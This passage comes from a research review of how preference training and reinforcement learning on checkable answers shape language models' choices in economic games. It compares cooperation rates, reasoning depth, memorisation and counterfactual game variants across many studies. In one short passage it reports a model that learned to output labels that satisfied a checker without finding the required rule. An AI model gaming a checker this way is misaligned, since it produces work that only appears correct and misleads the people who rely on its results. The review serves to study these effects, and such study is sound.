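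A preference should also carry over from one game to another. If a model cooperates because it gives weight to the other player's payoff, it should also be generous when dividing money. Affonso reports that demands in bargaining did not depend on how cooperative a model was, which counts against a single general preference. But Affonso also finds that Anthropic's models offered more and demanded less than OpenAI's newest ones, so the evidence is mixed.

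Since training produced both the preferences and the reasoning, the useful question is whether a trait comes from a particular company's training methods. If it does, the trait should recur across that company's models and set them apart from others. When Affonso grouped the models by the vocabulary of their written reasoning, only Anthropic's formed a clear cluster. OpenAI's models resembled those of other companies more than they resembled each other. Even a consistent company style would not identify preference training as the cause, because companies can also differ in their pretraining text, demonstrations and other rewards.

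Open checkpoints show how much a trait such as cooperation can change within one training run. Liu and colleagues followed one model, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages. The stage after RLHF, reinforcement learning for instruction following, raised the model's average cooperation again in both single decisions and repeated games, but the sharper decline in cooperation with a longer history remained. Someone who tested only the released model would see the combined result and could not tell which stage caused each change.

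## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Companies use reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR) to produce reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. In games, these models usually get higher depth scores than standard models, which answer more or less directly. The higher scores may come from reasoning further ahead about opponents, but the training could also raise them in other ways.

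### One training step

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the version of RLVR behind most open reasoning models. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, say eight. A checker compares each final answer with an answer key and gives it a reward *r* of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training program then calculates an advantage for each answer *i*, which shows how it did relative to its group:

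*A*_i = (*r*_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The constant ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the passing answers more probable and the failing ones less probable, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can move the probability of any token. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

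Suppose the problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma and the answer key gives "defect". If a model cooperates in six of its eight attempts, training reinforces its two defections, and after enough such steps it will defect almost every time. The reward depends only on the final move, so the model gets the same reward whether it compared the rows of the table or remembered a sentence about dominant strategies. Gupta and Joshi note that this training amplifies whatever the checker accepts. They cite a logic benchmark where models were supposed to find a general rule but the checker tested only the labels the rule should produce. One model trained with RLVR listed the labels without finding the rule on up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks.

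### Three explanations of a higher score

A reasoning model may score higher because it computes more steps. If longer working passes the check more often, training makes it more common. A model that has learned to follow a chain of deductions in a maths problem may also follow the chain of replies from 20 to 19 to 18. If this explanation is right, the score measures strategic reasoning, as experimenters intend.

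The model may instead have learned, from practising on many problems with an answer key, to treat a game as an exam question with one correct answer. Given a table of payoffs, it would then answer with the equilibrium. It would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and choose 0 in the beauty contest regardless of its opponents, and a depth estimator would give both moves its highest score.

Another possibility is that the training problems included games like those in the test. The model would then have learned the right moves for these games, or a method that works only on games of that kind. This differs from recall of pretraining text because the model could have learned by playing the game for reward, without ever reading about it.

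More than one explanation can be true of the same model. For example, a model could compute the equilibrium carefully because it treats the game as an exam.

### Reasoning models against standard models

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, favour the computation explanation. They compared three standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with three reasoning models (o1-preview, Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking), all since replaced by newer models. Each model gave 100 independent responses in the beauty contest, the 11–20 game and a guessing game in which the two players have different incentives. In the standard beauty contest, the reasoning models reasoned one to two levels deeper on average, and o1-preview reasoned the deepest. Kader and Lee say the "most likely explanation" is the models'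 enhanced reasoning techniques, meaning large-scale reinforcement learning and the step-by-step reasoning it encourages.

Kader and Lee's results fit the other explanations about as well. All three games are well known, and the level-k estimate has a top category for players who choose the equilibrium, so a model that gives a memorized answer of 0 is counted as reasoning at the deepest level. Kader and Lee also used a target of 4/3 of the average, which moves the equilibrium from 0 to 100, but Nagel's 1995 paper covers that version too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the standard models, also had a higher estimated depth of reasoning than human players in the beauty contest.

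A preliminary check in the same study is more helpful to their case. When Kader and Lee told the models what the other players would do, all six replied appropriately. The standard models could evidently take one step of reasoning when asked, but they less often took several steps unprompted. More computation would produce that kind of difference.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares cooperation in four pairs of models. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other player, who receives double. In its public goods game, four players can each contribute 100 points, which the program doubles and splits equally among them. Whatever the others do, a player who keeps the points ends up with more, by 100 points in the first game and 50 in the second. The last column of the table applies the earlier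 Prisoner's Dilemma formula, with a large γ, to the cooperation rates.

| Model | Cooperated in Prisoner's Dilemma (%) | Cooperated in public goods game (%) | Implied τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 | 0 or arbitrary |
| o1 | 16 | 20 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 | 0 or arbitrary |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 | 2 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 (ceiling) |
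| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 0 or arbitrary |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 | 93 | 0 or arbitrary |

By this measure, o1 reasons more deeply than GPT-4o. But DeepSeek-V3, a standard model, reasons more deeply than o1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows no depth even with thinking switched on.

Li and Shirado see a parallel with people, who in one well-known experiment gave more when they decided quickly. They suggest that training with human feedback makes a model generous by default and that reasoning then overrides this generosity. They also suggest that reasoning techniques carry over a zero-sum outlook from poker programs, but this is speculative.

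### Free-riding in groups

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. The program multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Before each round, every player chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without that option. The researchers ran the games between January and March 2025.

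| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding: gave 5 or fewer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every standard one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models' stated reasons and found that groups that drifted towards defection cited the Nash equilibrium more often than groups that became more cooperative, by 32 percentage points. A model would cite the equilibrium whether it had worked it out or had learned to answer with it. The written reasons may also be unreliable.

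Low contributions are not necessarily the more strategic choice here either. A punishment costs the punisher one token and the target three, so contributing can be the best response to players who punish. Each player earns 52 tokens per round if everyone cooperates fully and 40 if everyone free-rides. The o1-mini groups averaged just under 40, while the GPT-4o groups averaged 48.

### Why two products cannot isolate reasoning

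Li and Shirado assume that the models in each family share training data and algorithms because their release dates are close. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 that December. Outsiders cannot check the assumption, and in seven months OpenAI could have changed the pretraining text, the demonstrations, the preference comparisons and the hidden instructions as well as the reasoning. The gap between 95 and 16 per cent cooperation is the combined effect of everything that changed.

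Preference training alone could have produced a gap of that size. Going from 95 to 16 per cent divides the odds of cooperation by about 100, which by the formula in the previous section takes a shift of 4.6β in the reward difference between the two moves. If OpenAI's raters or their instructions favoured generosity somewhat less for o1 than for GPT-4o, o1 would cooperate less even if it reasoned exactly as GPT-4o does. The pairs in Kader and Lee's study have the same weakness, since Claude 4 is newer than Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 is newer than Gemini 1.5.

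The label "standard" may also be unreliable. Kader and Lee point out in a footnote that standard models released after the first reasoning models may have trained on reasoning models' outputs. If one did, comparing it with a reasoning model would understate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the standard model would already have some of that effect through those outputs.

Studies comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 disagree, which shows how little a single pair of models can establish. In Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma, V3 cooperated slightly more than R1 (3 per cent against 0 per cent). Affonso found that R1 cooperated more than V3, and the gap was the largest that a thinking mode produced in any of his three pairs. V3's behaviour also differed between studies. It almost never cooperated with Li and Shirado's unnamed partner, but it never free-rode in the groups that Guzman Piedrahita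 and colleagues observed.

### Tests that hold the weights fixed

A researcher can avoid these problems by varying how much a single model reasons. Li and Shirado did this with GPT-4o in the public goods game. When the prompt required a single step, the model cooperated in 96 of 100 trials. With five or six written steps, cooperation fell by about 60 per cent, and with 15 steps the model cooperated in 33 of 100 trials. In a separate test, they showed the model its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again, which made it 57.7 per cent less likely to cooperate.

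The weights were the same throughout, so differences in training cannot explain the drop in cooperation. Writing out steps is enough to make GPT-4o less cooperative, but this is weaker evidence about strategic depth than it seems. Keeping the points is always worth 50 more, which a player can work out without considering the other players. The extra steps therefore cannot have improved the choice by improving the model's beliefs about them, but they may have changed its aims. The prompt did not tell GPT-4o to maximise its own points, yet the last step in Li and Shirado's example sequence was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The request to reflect may also have suggested that the first answer was wrong. Making the same request after the model had defected would be a control for this.

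Models with an adjustable thinking mode can be tested in a second way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it, but its gifts in a dictator game, where one player divides 100 points, fell from 41 to 32. With o3-mini, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 as the effort setting went up, the opposite of what the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* suggests. This trend is uncertain because the last figure comes from a single run in which most players gave a lot and 30 per cent gave almost nothing.

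Affonso's comparison is the best support for the computation explanation. Thinking modes raised scores in the beauty contest and the centipede game in all three of his pairs. Two of the pairs (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each compared a single model with thinking on and off. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass, and reasoning back from the end leads a player to take it at once. More computation therefore seems to bring models closer to the equilibrium in games where finding it takes several steps. However, both games have well-known solutions, and a thinking mode may also give a model more opportunity to remember them. The effect of thinking modes on cooperation varied by company.

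Comparing two conditions on a model with fixed weights cannot show what RLVR contributed, because both conditions test the model after training. Measuring that contribution requires training a model with RLVR and testing it before and after.

### Games as training material

In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family on nine named matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes. A model earned a reward of 1 when its action satisfied the condition for a Nash equilibrium. To discourage memorising, the researchers varied the wording, added or subtracted 100 from all the payoffs, and randomly multiplied some of the payoff tables by −1. They trained other copies of the models on maths, tic-tac-toe or a social deduction game called Who's the Spy, then gave all the copies the same test on matrix games.

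| Training | 1.5 billion parameters: equilibrium actions (%) | 7 billion parameters: equilibrium actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7 | 40 |
| Maths | 21 | 39 |
| Who's the Spy | 21 | 43 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 32 | 57 |
| Matrix games | 44 | 64 |

Practice on matrix games helped most. Maths training tripled the small model's score but did not improve the larger one's, which counts against the idea that training on checkable answers generally makes a model play equilibria. Training on tic-tac-toe helped both models a good deal, so a company could raise its model's scores on matrix games without training it on any. Part of the small model's improvement probably has nothing to do with games. Its score before training was 7 per cent, far below what picking at random between two actions would achieve, so it must often have given unusable answers.

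The test used the kinds of games that the models had practised on, so a higher score could reflect a general method or nine learned answers. The transformations make the second less likely. Adding 100 preserves the equilibria, as Lyu and colleagues say the transformations do, but multiplying by −1 reverses every preference. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 3 from cooperating and 5 from defecting against a cooperator, and 0 and 1 against a defector. Reversing the signs changes these to −3 and −5, and 0 and −1, so cooperating is now always better. If the checker recalculated the equilibrium, the model had to look at the payoffs to earn its reward, which is good training. If the checker kept the original key, it rewarded the wrong move in every Prisoner's Dilemma with reversed signs.

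The reward also doesn't depend on how well a move does against a particular opponent. A model that learned perfectly from this training would play its part of an equilibrium against anyone, including Nagel's students, against whom a guess of 0 lost. An outsider cannot tell whether a closed model was trained this way.

### Creating an ability or selecting one

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces occasionally, so it is an open question how much it can add to what the model learned in pretraining. The answer affects how we should interpret a jump in reasoning depth between two models.

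In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models on about 19,000 positions from chess puzzles. They tried rewarding only the best move, and also rewarding every move according to a strong chess network's estimate of the chance of winning, which usually worked better. All the models levelled off at 25 to 30 per cent of puzzles solved, whereas the researchers put expert human performance at 60 to 80 per cent. They then had two of the models imitate 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning. The models' written analysis became much more thorough, but their performance still levelled off, and one of them did worse than before.

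The researchers blame the models' lack of chess knowledge. Before any chess training, none of the models could correctly write out a position after one to five given moves, and they did no better than about chance at choosing the better of two moves. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody repeated the experiment with models that had seen more chess in pretraining. The result may not carry over to matrix games, where the prompt contains all the rules and the arithmetic is easy. It does show that a model can learn to write like a strategist without playing like one, so longer reasoning is not in itself a sign of deeper strategic reasoning.

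Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled what the model knew before reinforcement learning. They invented an arithmetic with 11 relabelled symbols and two kinds of problem, in which the model either carried out a series of operations or found the unknown number that a series started from. They first taught a small Qwen2.5 model to solve both kinds by working forwards, by working backwards, or by a random mix of the two. They used problems with two to five steps for this training, then problems with six to nine steps for reinforcement learning.

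| Taught beforehand | Accuracy on 6–9 steps before reinforcement learning (%) | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5 | 50.8 |
| Forwards only | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0 | 95.7 |

The model that knew both methods learned within about 40 training steps to use the one that suited each problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. They also saw strategy improvement, which was slower. The model that only worked backwards went from 39 to 96 per cent on problems with an unknown, but stayed at 12 per cent on the others. Strategy improvement appeared only when the training problems were harder than the earlier examples. They never saw a model come up with a new method.

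If reinforcement learning works by selecting among methods a model already has, the exam explanation would be quite natural for games. Pretraining text contains both "find the equilibrium" and "guess what the others will do and choose the best reply". If the training problems reward the equilibrium, a model would soon learn to use the first method whenever it sees a table of payoffs, although it could still use the second. If reinforcement learning instead improves a method, it could deepen the model's reasoning by extending a chain of replies from two steps to six. This argument is an analogy from one small model on an artificial task. Krishnamurthy and colleagues mention contrary evidence, including a study in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it had only used separately. In their own experiment, that happened only if the earlier examples had included some combinations.

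### Gains from random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing abilities, it might raise scores even when the reward contains no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in some models. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The paper attributes the effect to the clipping rule, which can strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

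In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered the simpler explanation that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the unfinished problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero. When Wu and colleagues generated fresh arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains. Much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 also disappeared when they tested the model before reinforcement learning without the chat format, which had lowered its score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar concern about several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, whose starting scores did not match official or standardised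 ones.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen and colleagues replied that contamination could not fully explain the results because they had trained on problems from sources missing from Qwen2.5-Math's published list. But Wu and colleagues had found contamination in the test problems, which clean training problems do not rule out. Chen and colleagues also proposed a mechanism that does not depend on contamination: random rewards harm stronger models less because those models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favored memorization as the explanation. Training on incorrect rewards raised Qwen3-8B's scores but left those of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 about as low as before.

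In the latest reply, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did get gains from random rewards with OLMo 2, on newly generated problems that it could not have memorised. They compared two versions of the model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later phase on curated and task-focused text. Both versions learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, its accuracy rose from 2.5 per cent to at most 9.5, while the later version's rose from 13.5 to as much as 80. Those are the best of 16 runs, however, and the average gains were only 0.6 and 4.5 points. A small average gain with a huge spread resembles what Wu and colleagues had described as unstable training.

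In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent, but without the instruction accuracy never went above 23 per cent. Neither version gave the model any mathematics to learn from, so an exam-like instruction was enough to bring out a better way of answering.

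The dispute matters for depth scores whichever side is right. A reasoning model may do better than its predecessor in the beauty contest because reinforcement learning made it more likely to retrieve the published solution, and that problem has probably been reprinted more widely than most in MATH-500. A low score can also mislead. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both started at 3.5 per cent on new arithmetic problems, this time with correct rewards. In their best runs, one checkpoint reached 8.5 per cent and the other 55 per cent. Two models with the same shallow score in a game could differ just as much in what a little more training would bring out.

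### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts different behaviour when a researcher changes the reasoning allowance, the opponent or the game.

| Change | More computation | Exam habit | Practice on similar games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller reasoning allowance for the same model | Depth falls | Little change if the equilibrium is easy to find | Little change in familiar games |
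| Opponents known not to play the equilibrium | Best response to them | Equilibrium anyway | Depends on what training rewarded |
| Unfamiliar game that needs equally many steps | Depth stays the same | Equilibrium, if the model can find it | Depth falls |
| Same payoffs in an everyday setting, with no sign of a test | Little change | Fewer equilibrium moves | Fewer, if the model no longer recognises the game |

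Of these, changing the opponents best distinguishes computation from an exam habit. Suppose a model plays the two-thirds contest with ten others and learns that all of them will name 50. The best number is about 32. A model that names 0 loses, because the average is then about 45 and the target about 30, which is closer to 50 than to 0. The prompt should state the opponents' choices as a fact about the game and not ask for the best response, since Kader and Lee's standard models could already answer that question.

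Some results rule out the simplest form of the exam habit, a reflex to defect. In the harmony game, cooperating yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that reasoning models cooperated there in every round, while standard models often failed to and reacted to irrelevant details such as the other player's reputation. The reasoning models may have been calculating their payoffs, but a habit of looking for the equilibrium in every payoff table would produce the same behavior. In Li and Shirado's study, o1 did not simply play the equilibrium. It contributed more when it shared a group with GPT-4o and when more points were at stake, although the number of points does not change the equilibrium.

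The practice explanation is the hardest for an outsider to test. A drop in performance on an unfamiliar game would support it, but could also mean that the new game is harder to understand. The researcher would need to show that the familiar and unfamiliar games are equally difficult for people, or for models known to have had no such practice.

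## Altered and newly generated games

A remembered answer depends on features of the prompt that match the training text, such as the action names, the wording or the usual payoffs, while a best response depends on the payoffs and on what the player expects the other player to do. A researcher can change the action names and wording separately from the payoffs and see which changes affect the model's choice.

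### Which changes should matter

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) formally defines when a change to a game's description should make no difference. Two descriptions of a game are payoff-equivalent if each action in one corresponds to exactly one action in the other, and corresponding pairs of actions give both players the same payoffs. The researcher runs each description many times, translates the answers back into the original action names and compares the share of runs in which the model chooses each action. With 100 runs of each description and shares near one half, the difference between two shares has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a gap of ten points may be noise.

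| Change | A player who best-responds | A player who repeats a remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rename or reorder the actions | Same action under its new name | May lose the answer or attach it to the wrong action |
| Add a constant to all payoffs | Same action | Same action, unless it recognised the exact numbers |
| Keep the names, change which action pays more | Different action | Same action |
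| Raise the other player's payoff whenever you cooperate | Same action if selfish, more cooperation if considerate | Same action |

The last change tests for a preference without altering the strategic problem. Suppose the other player gets 10 extra points whenever the model cooperates. The model's own payoffs don't change, and the other player has no new reason to prefer either move, because the bonus doesn't depend on its own choice. A selfish model should play as before at any depth of reasoning.

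Tests in which the choice should stay the same are easy to pass without reasoning. A model that always cooperates passes them, and so does one that recognises a Prisoner's Dilemma from the order of its payoffs. A model can also fail them just because it prefers certain action labels. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) repeated its experiments with the labels A and B swapped, and again with Z and Y. The models inferred their opponents' strategies about equally well each time, but they were biased towards particular letters. It is safest to run every game under each assignment of labels and average the results.

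### Adding to payoffs and multiplying them

Adding the same constant to all of a player's payoffs changes the expected payoff of every action by the same amount, so the best response stays the same. The choice probabilities in the logit rule also stay the same, because the constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number *c* also preserves the best responses, and therefore the equilibria, but it changes the logit probabilities. The rule now contains exp(λ*cU*) instead of exp(λ*U*), which has the same effect as making the player *c* times as precise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1, defecting against someone who cooperates half of the time is worth 1.5 more than cooperating. With λ = 1, the player defects in 82 per cent of games. If all payoffs are ten times as large, it defects almost always, and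 if they are a tenth as large, it defects in 54 per cent. To keep the prediction at 82 per cent when payoffs are ten times as large, the researcher has to divide λ by ten. If λ (or γ) is instead kept from the first version, the change in behaviour will be attributed to depth.

A real player may also care about the size or sign of the payoffs. Subtracting 10 from every payoff in this game turns each outcome into a loss, and a player who dislikes losses might choose differently even though no best response has changed.

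### New labels and new payoffs

Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the move names and the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, separately and together. Eight models, all since replaced, played 16 rounds of the original game with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1. The prompt did not name the game. One variant renamed the two moves "stag" and "hare" and kept the payoffs. Another kept the move names and used Stag Hunt payoffs. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does, and if only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. A third variant made both changes, which produces an ordinary Stag Hunt.

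The appendix appears to have swapped the results for new labels with those for the combined change. Its table for new labels lists pairs of models that earned 96 points each, but two players in this Prisoner's Dilemma cannot average more than 64 over 16 rounds. The table below assigns each set of figures to the variant whose payoffs it fits. It shows the average points a model earned against a copy of itself over five games per variant, with both using the plain prompt.

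| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | New labels | New payoffs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with or without thinking) | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 53 | 66 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 41 | 84 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 32 | 33 | 68 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 33 | 44 | 47 |
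| *Full cooperation* | *64* | *64* | *96* | *96* |
| *No cooperation* | *32* | *32* | *32* | *32* |

Against copies of themselves, the models in the first three rows cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and made the same move in all four variants. They earned more in two variants because cooperation paid more there. Georgousis and colleagues take the scores of 96 as evidence that the strongest models noticed the new incentives and moved from defection to cooperation, but these models were already cooperating. They did adjust to their opponent, since they earned about 30 of a possible 32 points against a program that always defected, which means they stopped cooperating after a round or two. Their scores against copies of themselves don't show whether they also responded to the payoffs.

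The results for Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking are better evidence. It defected throughout the original game but cooperated in many rounds once cooperation could be a best response. However, the standard deviation across its five games was 33 points, so its behavior must have varied widely between games. DeepSeek-R1 mostly played the safe move. With the new payoffs, cooperating is the best response if the other player cooperates with a probability above one third, so DeepSeek-R1 may have estimated a lower probability, avoided risk, or followed a memorized rule.

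Mistral Large seems to have relied on the names of the moves. In all nine combinations of prompts, it scored lower in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the moves had Stag Hunt names, and in seven of the nine it scored lower in the Stag Hunt when the moves had Prisoner's Dilemma names. A bias toward the word "cooperate" doesn't explain the second result, because it would have raised the score. The model did best when names and payoffs matched as they do in textbooks, which is what one would expect if it relied partly on recall. The paper also reports that new labels made many models much slower to adapt to simple programs, but the table behind that claim resembles the one for Stag Hunt payoffs and probably has the same mix-up.

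The researchers made similar changes to Rock–Paper–Scissors. When they reversed which move beats which, the stronger models stayed stable, while Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 became more erratic. The reversal is a weak test when the opponent is another language model, because the equilibrium is still to play each move a third of the time. In another variant, a win with Paper over Rock counted triple. Many models still played the three moves about equally often, which the researchers interpreted as reliance on the familiar solution.

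The new equilibrium is easy to get wrong, however. Each player chooses Scissors 60 per cent of the time and Rock and Paper 20 per cent each, although Scissors is the one move not involved in the triple win. A model that switched to Paper because it can now win three points would appear to respond to the incentives while moving away from the equilibrium. Total points do not reveal this mistake when a model plays a copy of itself, since one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who chooses all three moves equally often loses two-thirds of a point per round on average, but only against an opponent who exploits this. The models also had a limit of 50 output tokens, which left little room to work out the equilibrium.

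### Changing how a game ends

A researcher can also keep the labels and payoffs and change when the game ends. Teo (2026) did this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, with open Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In groups of four, each player had 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and every token in the shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. Teo specified when the game would end in some prompts and gave only a probability of another round in others.

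The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain, as the theory of repeated games predicts. The smaller models and all the base models played the same way under both descriptions. When the prompt then announced the final round, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature setting (temperature controls how random the sampling is). Teo concludes that the model had retrieved an association between long games and cooperation and was not reasoning backwards from the end.

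The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but there may be another reason contributions did not drop in the last round. A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 in total. A player who values the others' payoffs at more than half of its own will therefore contribute in every round, including one it knows to be the last. Such a player would not react to an uncertain end either, so a fixed preference cannot explain the whole pattern. The result also does not carry over to larger models. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last of ten rounds, and Teo accepts that models larger than those in this study may reason backwards.

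### Anonymous payoff tables

Altered versions of a famous game still resemble it. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, instead used random tables of numbers with no names or story, in which one player's gain was always the other's loss. The model had to propose probabilities for both players' actions, and the researchers scored the proposal by its exploitability, the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best response.

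If *A* is the table of payoffs to the row player, and *p* and *q* are the proposed probabilities for the row and column players, the exploitability is

max_i (*Aq*)_i − min_j (*p*ᵀ*A*)_j

The first term is the most that the row player could get against *q*. The second is what the row player would get if the column player played the best reply to *p*. The two are equal only at an equilibrium. Nie and colleagues divided the difference by twice the range of the payoffs and counted a game as solved if the best of four answers scored below 0.10. In matching pennies, the row player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they do not, and at equilibrium both players choose heads half of the time. If an answer gives the column player's probabilities correctly, it passes with any probability of heads between 30 and 70 per cent for the row player, but "always heads" scores 0.25 and fails.

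| Player | 2×2 solved (%) | 3×3 solved (%) | 5×5 solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34 | 18 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with three solved examples in the prompt | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Equal probability for every action | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| The one action with the best worst outcome | 72 | 74 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on a solver's answers | 100 | 97 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B rewarded for low exploitability | 85 | 66 | 37 |

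The paper reports that the untrained model does very well on named games and concludes that it looks up their solutions. Its low scores on small unfamiliar tables do show that it could not reliably solve them under these conditions. A rule that ignores the opponent did twice as well as the model on the 2×2 games. That rule is hard to beat because about two-thirds of random 2×2 games of this kind have an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

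The comparison with named games is less convincing as a measure of recall, because the games differ in much more than their names. Named games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes are not zero-sum and usually require a model to pick only one action, whereas the random games required two sets of probabilities in a strict machine-readable format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave usable output in only 8 per cent of its attempts and solved about 1 per cent of the games, but the researchers decline to treat this result as a measure of reasoning. On 5×5 tables, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a player who writes "0.2" for every action, so some of its failures may also come from the format. The study has 50 games per size and covers little beyond this 9-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than the commercial models of 2026.

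The gains from training show that a low score is a poor guide to what a model could learn. Training raised the model's score on 5×5 games from 2 to 61 per cent, or from 0 to 33 per cent counting only its first answer. The model could not have memorised the answers, because the training games were all newly generated and either 2×2 or 3×3. Rewarding low exploitability worked less reliably, with scores of 58, 40 and 14 per cent in three runs.

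Nie and colleagues also checked whether the trained models respected the symmetries of a game. Shuffling the rows and columns changed the reward, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.02 to 0.05 on average, and shifting or rescaling the payoffs changed it by 0.03 to 0.04. A player who always gives every action equal probability would pass these tests perfectly, so the results are informative only when the success rate is also high. The paper doesn't report these figures for the untrained model, so it gives no direct evidence that shuffling a table affects that model's reward.

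In another experiment, they separated the size of a game from its difficulty by enlarging 3×3 games to 12×12 with actions that neither player should ever use. The model trained on a solver's answers solved 95 per cent of these, compared with 1 per cent of fully random 12×12 games. When the added actions were random and so changed the solution, it solved 6 per cent. Researchers could lengthen a new game in the same way to match a familiar one, or a familiar game to match a new one, without changing the reasoning it requires.

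### Separating difficulty from familiarity

When a model does worse on new games than on familiar ones, some of the drop may be because the new games are harder. A control with no exposure to the familiar games can be used to estimate how much. All the numbers in the example below are invented.

| Invented example | Familiar games solved (%) | New games solved (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
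| Closed model | 95 | 60 | −35 |
| Control without exposure | 80 | 70 | −10 |

The control had no familiarity to lose, so its 10-point drop measures the difference in difficulty. If the closed model would also have lost 10 points from difficulty alone, difficulty does not explain the other 25 points of its drop. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

The control is the weakest point in practice, because any training set of ordinary web text almost certainly includes descriptions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the control was also trained on the familiar games, its own drop includes some lost recall, so the 25-point estimate is probably too low. People who have not studied game theory could serve as a control, although a game may be hard for people and easy for a model. For a recently published game, the control could be a model that finished training before the game's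 publication.

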